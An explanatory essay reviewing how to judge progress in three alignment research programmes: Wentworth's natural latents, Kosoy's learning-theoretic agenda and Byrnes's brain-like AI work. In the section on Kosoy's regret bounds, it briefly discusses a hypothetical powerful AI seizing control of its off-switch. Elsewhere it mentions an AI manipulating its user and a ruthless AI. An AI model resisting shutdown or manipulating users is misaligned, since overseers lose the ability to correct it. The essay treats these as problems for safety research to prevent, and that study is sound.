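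The theorem also shows when two minds can translate each other's concepts. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$, and each has a latent that explains everything the two parts have in common. Alice wants to be sure that she could work out her latent from Bob's, whatever his is. The theorem guarantees this if and only if her latent is natural. It must be natural because Bob might use $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as his latent, since either one trivially explains the overlap. Alice's latent must therefore be recoverable from each part alone, which is the second condition for a natural latent.

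This improves on the mathematics the reviewers saw. It works for finite systems and tolerates approximation, which answers Soares's main complaint. Wentworth and Lorell set aside the objection about descriptions by assuming that Alice and Bob already agree on how to divide the world into $X_1$ and $X_2$. The objection about ciphers still stands, because the theorem guarantees that a translation from Bob's latent to Alice's exists, but not that anyone could compute it in practice.

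### What happened when he applied it

An experiment that predates natural latents failed in a useful way. The bacterium *E. coli* finds food by checking whether the sugar around it is increasing. If it is, the bacterium keeps swimming. Otherwise, it tumbles and sets off in a random direction. As Wentworth told AXRP, biologists describe this as collecting information and making decisions, but their equations contain nothing labelled as a belief or a goal.

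Wentworth searched a set of these equations for a very simple kind of hidden world model, in which one unseen cause explains several independent clues. He reports in *The Plan − 2023 Version* that the results were extremely unstable because his definition left far too much undetermined. He concluded that he had left out some constraints, probably including one that the variables in an agent's model correspond to real things around it. Saying what "correspond" means requires a theory of abstraction, so he learned from the failure that he needed to work on abstraction.

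His next tests were less informative. In 2022 he and another researcher, Jeffery Andrade, each tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. People who watch it quickly pick out recurring objects, such as the "gliders" that move across the grid, so a working theory ought to find them too. *The Plan − 2022 Update* says only that the attempts "basically did not work".

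That year he also tried to find abstractions in a small network that generates images in the style of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. He reported that this worked quite well. Two years later he explained that he had been satisfied if a change inside the network moved anything in the image in any natural way. Neither experiment had a write-up when he reported it, so readers had to rely on his verdict.

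The most serious attempt began in late 2023, when Wentworth and Lorell set out to build an image editor. They took a standard image-generating network and looked for natural latents inside it. If these matched human concepts better than those found by earlier methods, a user could change one recognisable thing, such as the position of a person's head, without changing the rest. They planned to turn a working version into a simple product and learn from its users.

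They knew that getting a theory to work usually takes many rounds of trial and revision, and they tried to skip most of them by doing the easiest and crudest thing at every step. They hoped this would be enough, or that they would at least learn something from failing. After three to four months, the editor did not work very well, and they had learned little. Both now consider the project a fairly major mistake.

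By Wentworth's own account, the editor did about as well as the MNIST experiment. He called the MNIST experiment a success and the editor a failure because he had raised his standard in between. The higher standard was sensible, since nobody would use an editor that moves things at random. But by that standard the 2022 result counts for very little, and the algorithms' performance on images had hardly improved three years after he first hoped to demonstrate them.

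The failed editor's implications for the theory are less clear. Natural latents might be the wrong account of human concepts, or the account might be right and the shortcuts too crude to show it. The failure could distinguish between these possibilities only if Wentworth and Lorell had some reason to expect the editor to work if the theory was true, and they thought from the start that it probably wouldn't.

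In 2024 they also spent several weeks on fluid mechanics. Simulating a fluid takes a lot of computation because small eddies affect large currents, and engineers have to choose by hand which summaries of the small scale to keep. In Wentworth's view, a theory that found the right summaries automatically could make today's fluid simulators obsolete. This would have been an excellent test, because the new simulator's speed and accuracy could be compared directly with those of its rivals. The work produced nothing notable. At the end of that year they were working on another image-generating network, and the 2025 update reports no result from it.

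### The red flag

In 2022 Wentworth called it a potential red flag that theory was outpacing practice, but some of the theoretical progress turned out to be mistaken. *The Plan − 2022 Update* reports "a satisfying proof" that natural abstractions in a broad class of systems take the same simple form as the distribution of coin flips, and gives building the algorithms that follow from it as the next step. By March 2023 he had told Chan, Lang and Jenner that the proof was wrong and that he thought the statement itself was 80% likely to be false.

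The comparison Wentworth offered readers was wrong from the start because he had overestimated how far the theory had come. The practical work he planned next depended on that mistake. An outsider might have caught it by checking the proof, but he hadn't yet written it up, so his warning sign was only as reliable as his own judgment of the theory's progress.

In 2024 Wentworth replied that practice had gone about as he expected, which answers the question as he had framed it. But he had always expected practice to be hard, so it could have met his expectations without producing any working applications. Judged by results, the gap between theory and practice widened in the two years after the warning, because theory gained natural latents while the editor and the fluid project produced nothing that anyone could use.

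The reader who prompted that reply also worried that more theorems about other settings wouldn't be much progress if the hard part was applying them to deep learning. Wentworth replied that he worries more about the opposite mistake, learning things about today's networks that won't matter for tomorrow's. For example, a model that reasons at great length may in effect simulate a whole society in conversation, and its words then relate to its actions quite differently from a simple chatbot's. This is a fair reason not to build a theory around one kind of network. It is a weaker defence against the charge of having no applications, because an editor that worked on a 2023 network would have been good evidence for natural latents even after the network was obsolete.

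### The instrument and the missing theorem

In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, Wentworth describes a "pragmascope", an instrument he hopes for that would measure abstractions. The user would train a neural network on data from the environment, look inside it for the structures that correspond to natural abstractions, and translate those into a form people can read. Philosophers could then use measurements to settle what counts as a "thing".

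The second step depends on an unproved theorem that when training or evolution shapes a system, certain structures inside the system come to correspond to natural abstractions in its surroundings. Without this theorem, the user has to guess where in the network to look, which was the approach tried with the image editor.

The 2025 update lists what the theory still lacks on each side of this correspondence. On the environment side, natural latents indicate which information a good summary should contain but give much less guidance on how to represent it, which was the reviewers' point about ciphers. They also don't supply laws. A physicist might learn from the theory to track a gas's pressure, volume and temperature, but not how the three are related. Wentworth and Lorell also can't work backwards from a summary to a realistic small-scale picture. To fill in one patch of a fluid, they would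 first need a realistic boundary for it, and they don't know how to generate one. A simulator that moved between scales would need some such method.

They also want to know why people in so many fields draw the same sort of diagram, with boxes joined by lines, for everything from circuits to software. If all high-level descriptions naturally take this form, there should be a proof. One reader suggested that the form may come more from how people think than from how the world works. No textbook has a diagram explaining why methanol freezes at −98°C and not at −96°C, because it would need countless arrows and nobody could follow it. Chemists run a simulation instead. People may draw boxes and lines only for phenomena simple enough to be shown that way.

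The part of the theory about minds is much less developed. Wentworth wants a general enough account of how a network stores the structure of its environment that he could look inside one and discover structures he hadn't thought of. He regards singular learning theory as a probable foundation. Another reader objected that its basic version describes a learner that considers every possible setting of the network at once, whereas real networks improve by small local steps. Such steps will practically never find a solution that needs 1,000 parts in place before any of them helps, but they can find one in which each group of 50 parts brings some benefit of its own. The concepts a network ends up with may therefore depend on the steps it took in training as well as on the world it learned about.

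The theory also doesn't cover abstractions without uncertainty, such as the concepts of pure mathematics, because it defines everything through probabilities. One reader of the 2023 review asked how redundancy could account for the number three. A rug, a sweater and a bottle on the floor make three objects, yet none of them contains any trace of "three". Wentworth hoped that specialists in category theory, the mathematics of structures and the maps between them, would extend the theory to such cases.

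### Later objections and work by others

In 2025 a reader accused Wentworth of generalising from too few examples and so confusing a particular tree with the concept "tree". Wentworth has a partial answer, because he uses separate constructions for the two. The parts of an individual object are different patches or moments of it, and the parts of a category are its different members, so one can learn about windows in general from any good sample of them. The 2025 update says natural latents can identify some clusters of this second kind. But Soares had noticed a possible circularity, since someone has to know which objects are windows before asking what they have in common. The theory can describe both kinds of concept, but it hasn't been shown to discover the second kind without help.

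A more damaging objection is that the concepts alignment most needs may not be natural ones. The same reader thinks "love" and "humour" come easily to people because of how human brains work, and that an AI built differently might never form them. Soares likewise suspects that a definition loose enough to include windows will admit a huge number of natural abstractions, and that a mind's choice among them will depend on its design and goals. If they are right, Wentworth's theory could succeed completely with gases and trees and still not help anyone specify human values. Another reader replied that having a concept and being able to point to it inside a mind are separate problems, and that a humanlike design would help only with the first. Wentworth treats whether these concepts are natural as a question for experiment, which is another reason he needs the instrument.

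A critic of the whole family of convergence claims disputes even the gas example, arguing that to get temperature from the molecules, physicists first choose how coarsely to group microscopic states and also add an assumption about how the universe began. Different observers could make these choices differently. This seems least troubling for energy, which is conserved whatever observers choose, and more troubling for the everyday concepts that Wentworth hopes to reach by analogy.

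Only one to ten researchers work on any of this full-time, according to *Natural abstractions*, an entry in Shallow Review's survey of AI safety research. Besides Wentworth and Lorell's own paper, the theory it lists includes *Condensation*, which Sam Eisenstat, the former MIRI researcher, presents as a theory of concepts, and *Factored Space Models*, in which Garrabrant, Lang, Eisenstat and others study cause and effect between levels of abstraction. Three people from the agent foundations tradition have turned to Wentworth's subject, which supports his judgement that abstraction is a bottleneck but doesn't show that natural latents will resolve it.

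The best outside evidence is about convergence in general. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), by Minyoung Huh and colleagues, argues that different neural networks are coming to represent the world in similar ways. Wentworth and Lorell cite it alongside the finding that engineers can often merge separately trained networks into one that works. Such results make it more likely that shared concepts exist for a theory to explain. But networks might resemble one another because engineers build them alike and train them on much the same data, and a rival theory of concepts would predict the same resemblance. To support natural latents in particular, researchers would have to find variables in a trained network that meet the two conditions and show that they match human concepts better than the alternatives do. Shallow Review lists no outside experiment of that kind.

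## Progress by open problems and by task lists: Vanessa Kosoy and Steven Byrnes

Vanessa Kosoy has almost never said when she expects to discover something, so there are few predictions to check her progress against. She publishes lists of open mathematical problems and reports what she and others have proved about them. Steven Byrnes publishes a plan of work for the year and reviews it at the end. Outsiders can check both kinds of report more easily than a researcher's claim to be less confused, but neither is a good guide to how close anyone is to solving alignment.

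Kosoy calls her programme the learning-theoretic agenda, after learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much data and computing time a learner needs. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy (2023) describes its aim as a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents that could be used to prove that a particular AI design is aligned if certain assumptions hold. She works backwards, first writing down a guarantee that a safe agent should satisfy, then looking for an algorithm that provably satisfies it.

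### Regret bounds and irreversible mistakes

Most of these guarantees are regret bounds. A learner's regret is the reward it loses by not knowing from the start what kind of environment it is in. Let $V^*_\mu(T)$ be the expected reward of the best policy over $T$ steps in environment $\mu$, and let $V_\mu(T)$ be the learner's expected reward. The regret is

$$R_\mu(T) = V^*_\mu(T) - V_\mu(T).$$

A regret bound is a proof that this loss stays below some limit in every environment of a given class. If the limit is $10\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps, the learner loses at most 1,000 points over 10,000 steps (0.1 per step) and at most 10,000 points over a million steps (0.01 per step). In the long run, it does almost as well as if it had known the environment from the start. If the reward measures what people actually want, the bound also limits how badly the AI can fail them.

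Such proofs usually assume that the learner can recover from any mistake. Suppose it can press only one of two buttons, once. One button gives a reward of 1 on every later step, and the other gives nothing forever. If the learner presses the left button with probability $q$, its expected regret over $T$ steps is $(1-q)T$ if the left button is the good one and $qT$ if the right one is. At least one of these is $T/2$ or more, so no learner can keep its regret low in both cases. Kosoy calls irreversible mistakes like this "traps". Wiping out humanity would be a trap, so a guarantee that assumes there are no traps is of little use for safety.

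Kosoy's main answer in 2018 was to let the AI hand control to a human adviser. As Byrnes explains in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*, the AI keeps to actions it is fairly confident the human could take in the same situation, and it delegates less and less as it learns. An early version assumed that the human's most likely action was the best one. The next assumed only that the human sometimes took the best action and never fell into a trap, and a later proposal assumes even less. Kosoy describes this as her general method. She solves a simplified problem that keeps some of the core difficulty, then relaxes the assumptions. Readers can follow this kind of progress by comparing what successive theorems assume.

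The assumptions can still hide a difficulty. In 2018 Jessica Taylor questioned whether an adviser who acts sensibly alone would also do so after taking over from an AI whose plan they don't understand, such as a plan for a nuclear reactor. Kosoy then suggested in the agenda that the adviser keep a diary of their reasoning, and that an AI imitating the adviser be required to keep one too.

Even in environments without traps, a guarantee on regret can't depend only on how simple the environment is. Suppose the only reward lies behind a password of 20 random binary digits. Describing this environment takes little more than 20 bits, but a learner needs about half a million guesses on average to get in. Kosoy proposes treating random facts, which a learner can only find by chance, differently from patterns it could work out.

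### Infra-Bayesianism and the worst case

Standard guarantees also assume that the true environment is among the learner's hypotheses. An agent like Emmy, who is smaller than the world she lives in, can't rely on that assumption. Kosoy and Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to address this problem, and MIRI named it among its most interesting public work of 2020.

In ordinary Bayesian reasoning, a hypothesis assigns a probability to everything the agent might see. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions, meaning a set that contains every mixture of its members. Suppose the world is an endless string of bits and the agent notices that every odd-numbered bit is 0. Its hypothesis can be the set of all distributions in which the odd bits are 0. The agent can use this hypothesis without assigning probabilities to the even bits, which might follow a rule too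 complicated for any computer.

The agent then chooses the policy with the best worst case. If $\Phi$ is the set of environments it considers possible and $U$ is its utility, it picks the policy $\pi$ that achieves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\mu \in \Phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi}[U].$$

Suppose option A pays 1 with a probability the agent knows only to be between 0.2 and 0.6, while option B pays 0.3 for certain. A's worst-case expected payoff is 0.2, so the agent takes B. Choosing between them by coin toss doesn't help, because any chance of choosing A lowers the worst case below 0.3. A Bayesian who thought every probability in the range equally likely would value A at 0.4 and take it.

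The agent can still learn if it divides the range into two hypotheses, "between 0.2 and 0.4" and "between 0.4 and 0.6", and tries A often enough to find out which is right. If the higher range is right, A is worth at least 0.4 and the agent should switch to it. But if the agent has only the single wide hypothesis, it will keep choosing B even if A would have given a reward 60% of the time. Its ordinary regret is then 0.3 a round forever, but its infra-Bayesian regret is zero, because 0.3 a round is the most reward that any policy could guarantee under that hypothesis. An infra-Bayesian regret bound therefore guarantees less than an ordinary one, but it covers worlds that the agent can't fully model.

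It isn't obvious that the agent should judge its options by the worst case. If it knew nothing about A's probability, it would prefer a guaranteed payment of 0.01. Kosoy has a conjecture about which axioms would single out the worst-case rule, and says that a proof would answer much of the doubt about it. She hadn't proved it when she reviewed the agenda around the start of 2025.

### What happened to the problems of 2018

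Kosoy published the agenda in 2018 and revised it in 2023. She has since added notes to the 2023 version and reviewed developments in a comment on it. The table follows the main problems through these documents.

| Problem | On the 2018 list? | Position in 2023 | Later news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worlds too complex for the agent to model | Yes | Partly solved by infra-Bayesianism | Appel and Kosoy proved more general regret bounds |
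| Choices that someone else has predicted | Yes | Infra-Bayesian hypotheses can describe them | None |
| Traps | Yes | Open | Some ideas, full analysis still to come |
| Agents that assume they have a special place in the universe | Yes | Partly solved, with an odd restriction on values | A proposed way to lift the restriction |
| A preference for simple hypotheses that a real computer could apply | Yes | Open | "Still very much open"; new results on prediction |
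| Learning values with a human adviser | Yes | Replaced by another proposal, superimitation | Superimitation renamed |
| Self-improvement | Yes, at low priority | Part of the work on agents that reason about their own computations | Several short notes |
| Password games | No | Open | None |
| Goals about things the agent can't observe | No | Several proposals | New examples |
| Telling which systems are agents, and what they want | No | A proposed measure of agency | One conjecture false as stated |

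By 2023 Kosoy had fairly good partial results but had not completely solved any of the five key problems into which she now grouped her research. The list had also grown, so nobody can measure her progress as a fraction of a fixed total. She had warned in 2018 that the whole breakdown would probably change as she learned more.

She did set two useful tests in advance. In 2018 she wrote that any theory of agents in worlds more complex than themselves should give reasonable results when several agents interact, and should cope with puzzles in which someone has predicted the agent's choice. Infra-Bayesianism passed the prediction test but had made less headway on games. In 2023 the only case Kosoy called completely straightforward was the two-player zero-sum game, which she had already called obvious in 2018. In that game, each player can treat the other as the imaginary opponent who brings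 about the worst case. For other games she was unsure whether recovering ordinary game theory was even a reasonable goal. By early 2025 she thought the most promising approach to several agents was infra-Bayesian haggling, which Hanna Gabor, one of her trainees, had written up.

The restriction on values in the table comes from infra-Bayesian physicalism, a version of the theory that describes the universe by the computations it runs and gives the agent no special place. In the original version, the agent couldn't treat running any computation as bad, so it couldn't object to a simulation of someone suffering. Kosoy called this by far the biggest problem with the framework, and later described her own solution as "seemingly satisfactory".

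Her notes on the 2023 version include setbacks as well as successes. One model she had proposed was already known under another name. Other researchers had made significant progress on a different item without her knowing. A conjecture about inferring an agent's goals, which she had stated precisely enough for someone to refute, also failed. It held that if a policy is ideal for two utility functions, they must differ only in minor respects. Kosoy writes that this is false as stated, though other versions might be true.

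Superimitation is Kosoy's example of how the theory might lead to a full solution. Under each hypothesis about the universe, the AI would find all the agents and identify its user by the close loop of cause and effect between the user and the AI when the AI starts up. It would then infer the user's goals and pursue them more effectively than the user could. It would consult only the user's past self, so it would gain nothing by manipulating the user later.

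Kosoy expected the proposal to develop from an informal model into a rigorous toy model and then a more realistic one. She would call a model semi-realistic if people could conceivably build it in a world that had stopped developing more capable AI and had a hundred years to spare. In 2023 the proposal was at the informal stage.

### No odds and few dates

Kosoy attached no dates to these stages. In 2023 she was fairly optimistic that her agenda would lead to a solution, but found it much harder to say whether the solution would arrive in time. She gave no odds for either. The only year she named was 2028, in a remark about survival. She signed off to readers with "See you all in 2028!" and added the footnote "I hope...".

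Kosoy thought progress had been "pretty good" for the hours people had put in, but that most of the work still lay ahead, so she wanted to recruit more researchers. Soares had argued that adding researchers to an alignment programme doesn't help much. Kosoy replied that her list was full of problems that people could tackle in parallel. Around the start of 2025 she still had more such problems than researchers.

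Kosoy's unsuccessful appeal on Manifund for funding to hire a third researcher was a chance to test this. With about a year of funding, she aimed to find and hire someone suitable, train them, and write new papers with them. She named three areas for the papers but no theorem to prove in any of them. She thought the project would most likely fail because she found nobody suitable, because the new researcher lacked the necessary skill, or because the research direction mostly didn't work out.

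Kosoy and Appel, the whole team at the time, had spent about $400,000 in the previous year. The money came from ARIA (a British government research agency), a donor lottery, the Long-Term Future Fund, MIRI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A donor could easily have checked whether Kosoy had hired someone and published papers, but would have had to compare the papers with the agenda to judge whether they mattered.

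### The papers of 2025 and 2026

The agenda has produced several new theorems since the 2023 update. In her master's thesis, Kosoy proved regret bounds for an infra-Bayesian version of the bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain payoffs. She says the result matters mainly because it makes her more confident that infra-Bayesianism is viable.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), by Appel and Kosoy, goes much further, extending a broad existing theory of regret to models that assign each decision a set of possible probability distributions. In 2023 Kosoy had included in her list of open problems an infra-Bayesian version of a particular measure of how hard an environment is to learn. She later wrote "We did even better" beside that item. This is probably the clearest case of a problem on her list leading to a theorem. She also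 sees important connections between this work and logical induction, which she had criticised for giving no useful rates of learning and for ignoring how well an agent achieves its goals.

In *Ambiguous Online Learning*, Kosoy (2025) studies a learner that may offer several answers at once. A prediction counts as correct if it includes the right answer and nothing that the true rule forbids. Kosoy proves that, for any class of rules, the best possible limit on mistakes over $N$ rounds either stays constant, grows like $\sqrt{N}$, or grows like $N$, apart from logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants, over 10,000 rounds these rates correspond to a handful of mistakes, about a hundred, and a mistake in nearly every round.

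In 2026 Kosoy began a series on predicting sequences of symbols. She wanted a method that runs quickly, has a proven limit on its mistakes, and eventually predicts rich families of patterns almost perfectly. Kosoy (2026) notes in *Stringological sequence prediction III* that plenty of earlier work meets any two of these requirements. For example, Solomonoff's ideal predictor isn't computable, and deep learning works extremely well in practice but lacks strong proven limits on its mistakes.

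*Stringological sequence prediction I* (Kosoy, 2026) meets all three for certain repetitive sequences. The Thue–Morse sequence, for example, starts with 0 and grows by adding a copy of itself with every digit flipped: 0, 01, 0110, 01101001. It never settles into a repeating cycle, but a machine with two states can find any digit by checking whether its position, written in binary, contains an odd number of 1s. For sequences that a small machine can compute like this, the limit on mistakes grows only with the square of the logarithm of the length. Going from a million symbols to a trillion roughly quadruples the limit.

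The same paper covers sequences that a short list of instructions can build, where each instruction joins pieces already built. For example, twenty instructions that each double the sequence turn one symbol into more than a million. Kosoy chose the length of this list as her measure because many things in the world have parts made of smaller parts. In 2018 she had called for guarantees that take advantage of such hierarchies, and eight years later she had one for prediction, but not for an agent that acts.

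*Stringological sequence prediction II* (2026) covers a broader family of patterns, with a method that is fast and makes few mistakes but has no useful limit on how much memory it uses. The third paper restores a memory limit by narrowing the family again. Kosoy doesn't know whether this trade-off is unavoidable and leaves it as an open problem.

### What the proofs leave open

All these results are conditional. The theorems on sequences show that if a sequence is simple in a particular sense, the predictor will make few mistakes. They don't show that the data an advanced AI learns from is simple in that sense, or that anyone will build an AI that uses such an algorithm. They also don't cover actions, goals or traps, so most of the alignment problem remains.

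Kosoy acknowledges this gap. She compares an alignment proof to a proof in cryptography, which can show that a protocol is secure but can't stop people from using their birthday as a password. Such a proof replaces a long chain of informal arguments with a list of assumptions to check. She also expects the theory to help people who never calculate with it, much as engineers reason better about engines once they have the concepts of heat and temperature.

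Kosoy's research is far from today's AI partly by choice. Kosoy lists the theory of deep learning as a relevant direction but gives it low priority, because many academics already work on it and because a breakthrough might make AI more capable.

In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*, Byrnes has a more basic doubt about whether proving a regret bound can rule out dangerous behavior in powerful AI. The bound would guarantee that an AI scores well on its objective, so if seizing control of its off-switch would make it score badly, the proof would rule out the seizure without anyone having to study off-switches. Byrnes doubts that this indirect route will work because he expects powerful AI to improve its picture of the world by planning what to think about, and that thinking could itself go wrong in dangerous ways. Researchers would have to rule out those dangers before they could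 prove the bound.

Kosoy replied that she makes no strong claims about how the AI works inside, and that a regret bound is a useful requirement for many different algorithms. This is a good defence of the bound as a goal, but it doesn't answer Byrnes's worry that proving it for the systems that matter would require solving the hard safety problems first. Byrnes said he had low confidence in the post and thought Kosoy should carry on.

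Readers who reviewed the 2023 version also disagreed. One thought the agenda was underrated and suggested that Kosoy's problems might be among the main ones to give AI systems if large numbers of them come to do alignment research. Another admired the agenda but thought this kind of theory was overrated compared with efforts to automate alignment research. Theorem-proving AI systems could work on her precise conjectures, but many of her open problems first need a good definition or a natural class of models.

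### Byrnes's yearly reviews

Byrnes's reviews, *My AGI safety research*, cover 2022, 2024 and 2025. He writes for future programmers who have worked out how the brain learns and have to write the "reward function" in their code. Trial and error will work only until the system is too capable to fix safely, and he wants workable ideas published before then.

By the end of 2024, Byrnes had published a sketch of how the brain might produce compassion and the desire to follow norms. He expected more neuroscience to bring diminishing returns, so he planned to spend 2025 applying what he knew to alignment. The table draws on *My AGI safety research* for 2025, which also contains his plans for 2026.

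| Aim | What he did in 2025 | Plan for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Turn from neuroscience to alignment | Did so, with some neuroscience on the side | Continue |
| Find out why he disagrees with other researchers | Wrote on how fast AI will take off and why alignment is hard | None stated |
| Study a world with several competing AIs | Gave up after making notes | None stated |
| Find rewards that don't produce a ruthless AI | Wrote a series of posts and a glossary of new terms | Part of the main project |
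| Work out what an AI with human-like social instincts would do | Wrote three posts on human drives, but has no answer yet | Tackle the question directly |
| Find out whether good desires survive as an AI keeps learning | Wrote two posts and remains confused | Keep working on it, perhaps starting from the basics of ethics |
| Solve alignment for brain-like AI, or prove that nobody can | Did neither | Same goal |

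Byrnes says he stopped work on competing AIs because, while writing about the speed of AI progress, he became more convinced that a single system would end up dominant, which would make the question moot. He also admits that his notes had left him confused. The topic may come up again, because his biggest worry about copying human social instincts is that they might work well only in agents that live at human speed, in a society where nobody has too much power.

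That worry concerns one of the two broad solutions he has had in mind since at least 2022. The other is to give the AI particular desires directly, such as wanting to obey the law, and hope it keeps them as it learns and gains new options. During 2025 he realised the two are points on a spectrum. He now thinks both have severe, perhaps unsolvable, problems, and he has no better idea.

Byrnes did what he had planned and ended the year without a solution he believed in. He compares the work to wading through waist-deep mud, and says he finished 2025 "in a noticeably different part of the mud". To keep his spirits up, he listed things he hadn't known in 2024, and the list became quite long. It is decent evidence that he learned something, but any diligent researcher could fill such a list every year, even while working on a problem with no solution.

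Byrnes is open about his mistakes. In 2025 he published an important correction to a 2024 post. He also credits a colleague, Seth Herd, with catching an error in the draft of two posts on social drives, which led him to rethink and rewrite them completely. These corrections are more useful to outsiders than the list because they can compare the old claim with the new one.

The value of Byrnes's project depends on a forecast with no date. He guesses that systems trained like today's language models will stop improving before they reach what he calls AGI, and that brain-like AI will come later. At the end of 2025 he conceded that they hadn't stopped yet and joked that it must happen any day. Language models kept improving through 2026. He also argues, more cautiously, that nobody knows what form AGI will take and very few people are preparing for this one. That argument holds up better, but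 it means he could succeed completely and still have prepared for a different form of AGI from the one that arrives.

### Goals a researcher controls

Byrnes carried out his 2025 plan largely because it was within his control. He could decide to stop reading neuroscience and start writing about reward functions. Kosoy's Manifund goals are also largely within her control, although hiring depends partly on who applies. Wentworth's dated forecasts were mostly about discoveries, which hard work can't guarantee.

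Finishing planned work is therefore weak evidence that a solution is near. Suppose Byrnes would finish a planned set of posts nine times out of ten, whether alignment was nearly solved or decades away. Seeing the posts then gives a reader no reason to think either is more likely than before. A forecast of discovery is informative only because the researcher might well miss it. Suppose a researcher forecasts a discovery within a year, and would make the discovery in that time with 60% probability if the field was close to a solution but only 10% if it was far away. Success would multiply the odds that the field is close by 0.6/0.1, or 6, and failure would multiply them by 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. The figures in both examples are invented.

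Task lists have their own advantages. Funders can use them to see whether someone is working, and colleagues can object to a plan before a year is wasted on it. Byrnes ends his plan for 2026 by inviting anyone who thinks he should do something else to make the case. Task lists also give an honest researcher no reason to exaggerate how close a breakthrough is.

Kosoy's theorems are discoveries, so they are better evidence of progress than completed tasks. Without dates, though, a reader can't tell whether she is ahead or behind. Counting solved problems doesn't help either, because the problems vary so much in difficulty. Finding a way for a real computer to favour simple hypotheses might be harder than solving everything else on her list combined.

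Byrnes's main goal for 2026 is to solve alignment for brain-like AI, prove that it has no solution, or make progress towards either. Almost any progress would meet this goal, but he also says that a solution would include pseudocode for reward functions and training environments, and an account of which parts researchers could test in advance. Readers can look for these in his next review, though they won't be able to find out whether the pseudocode works on a brain-like AI until someone builds one.
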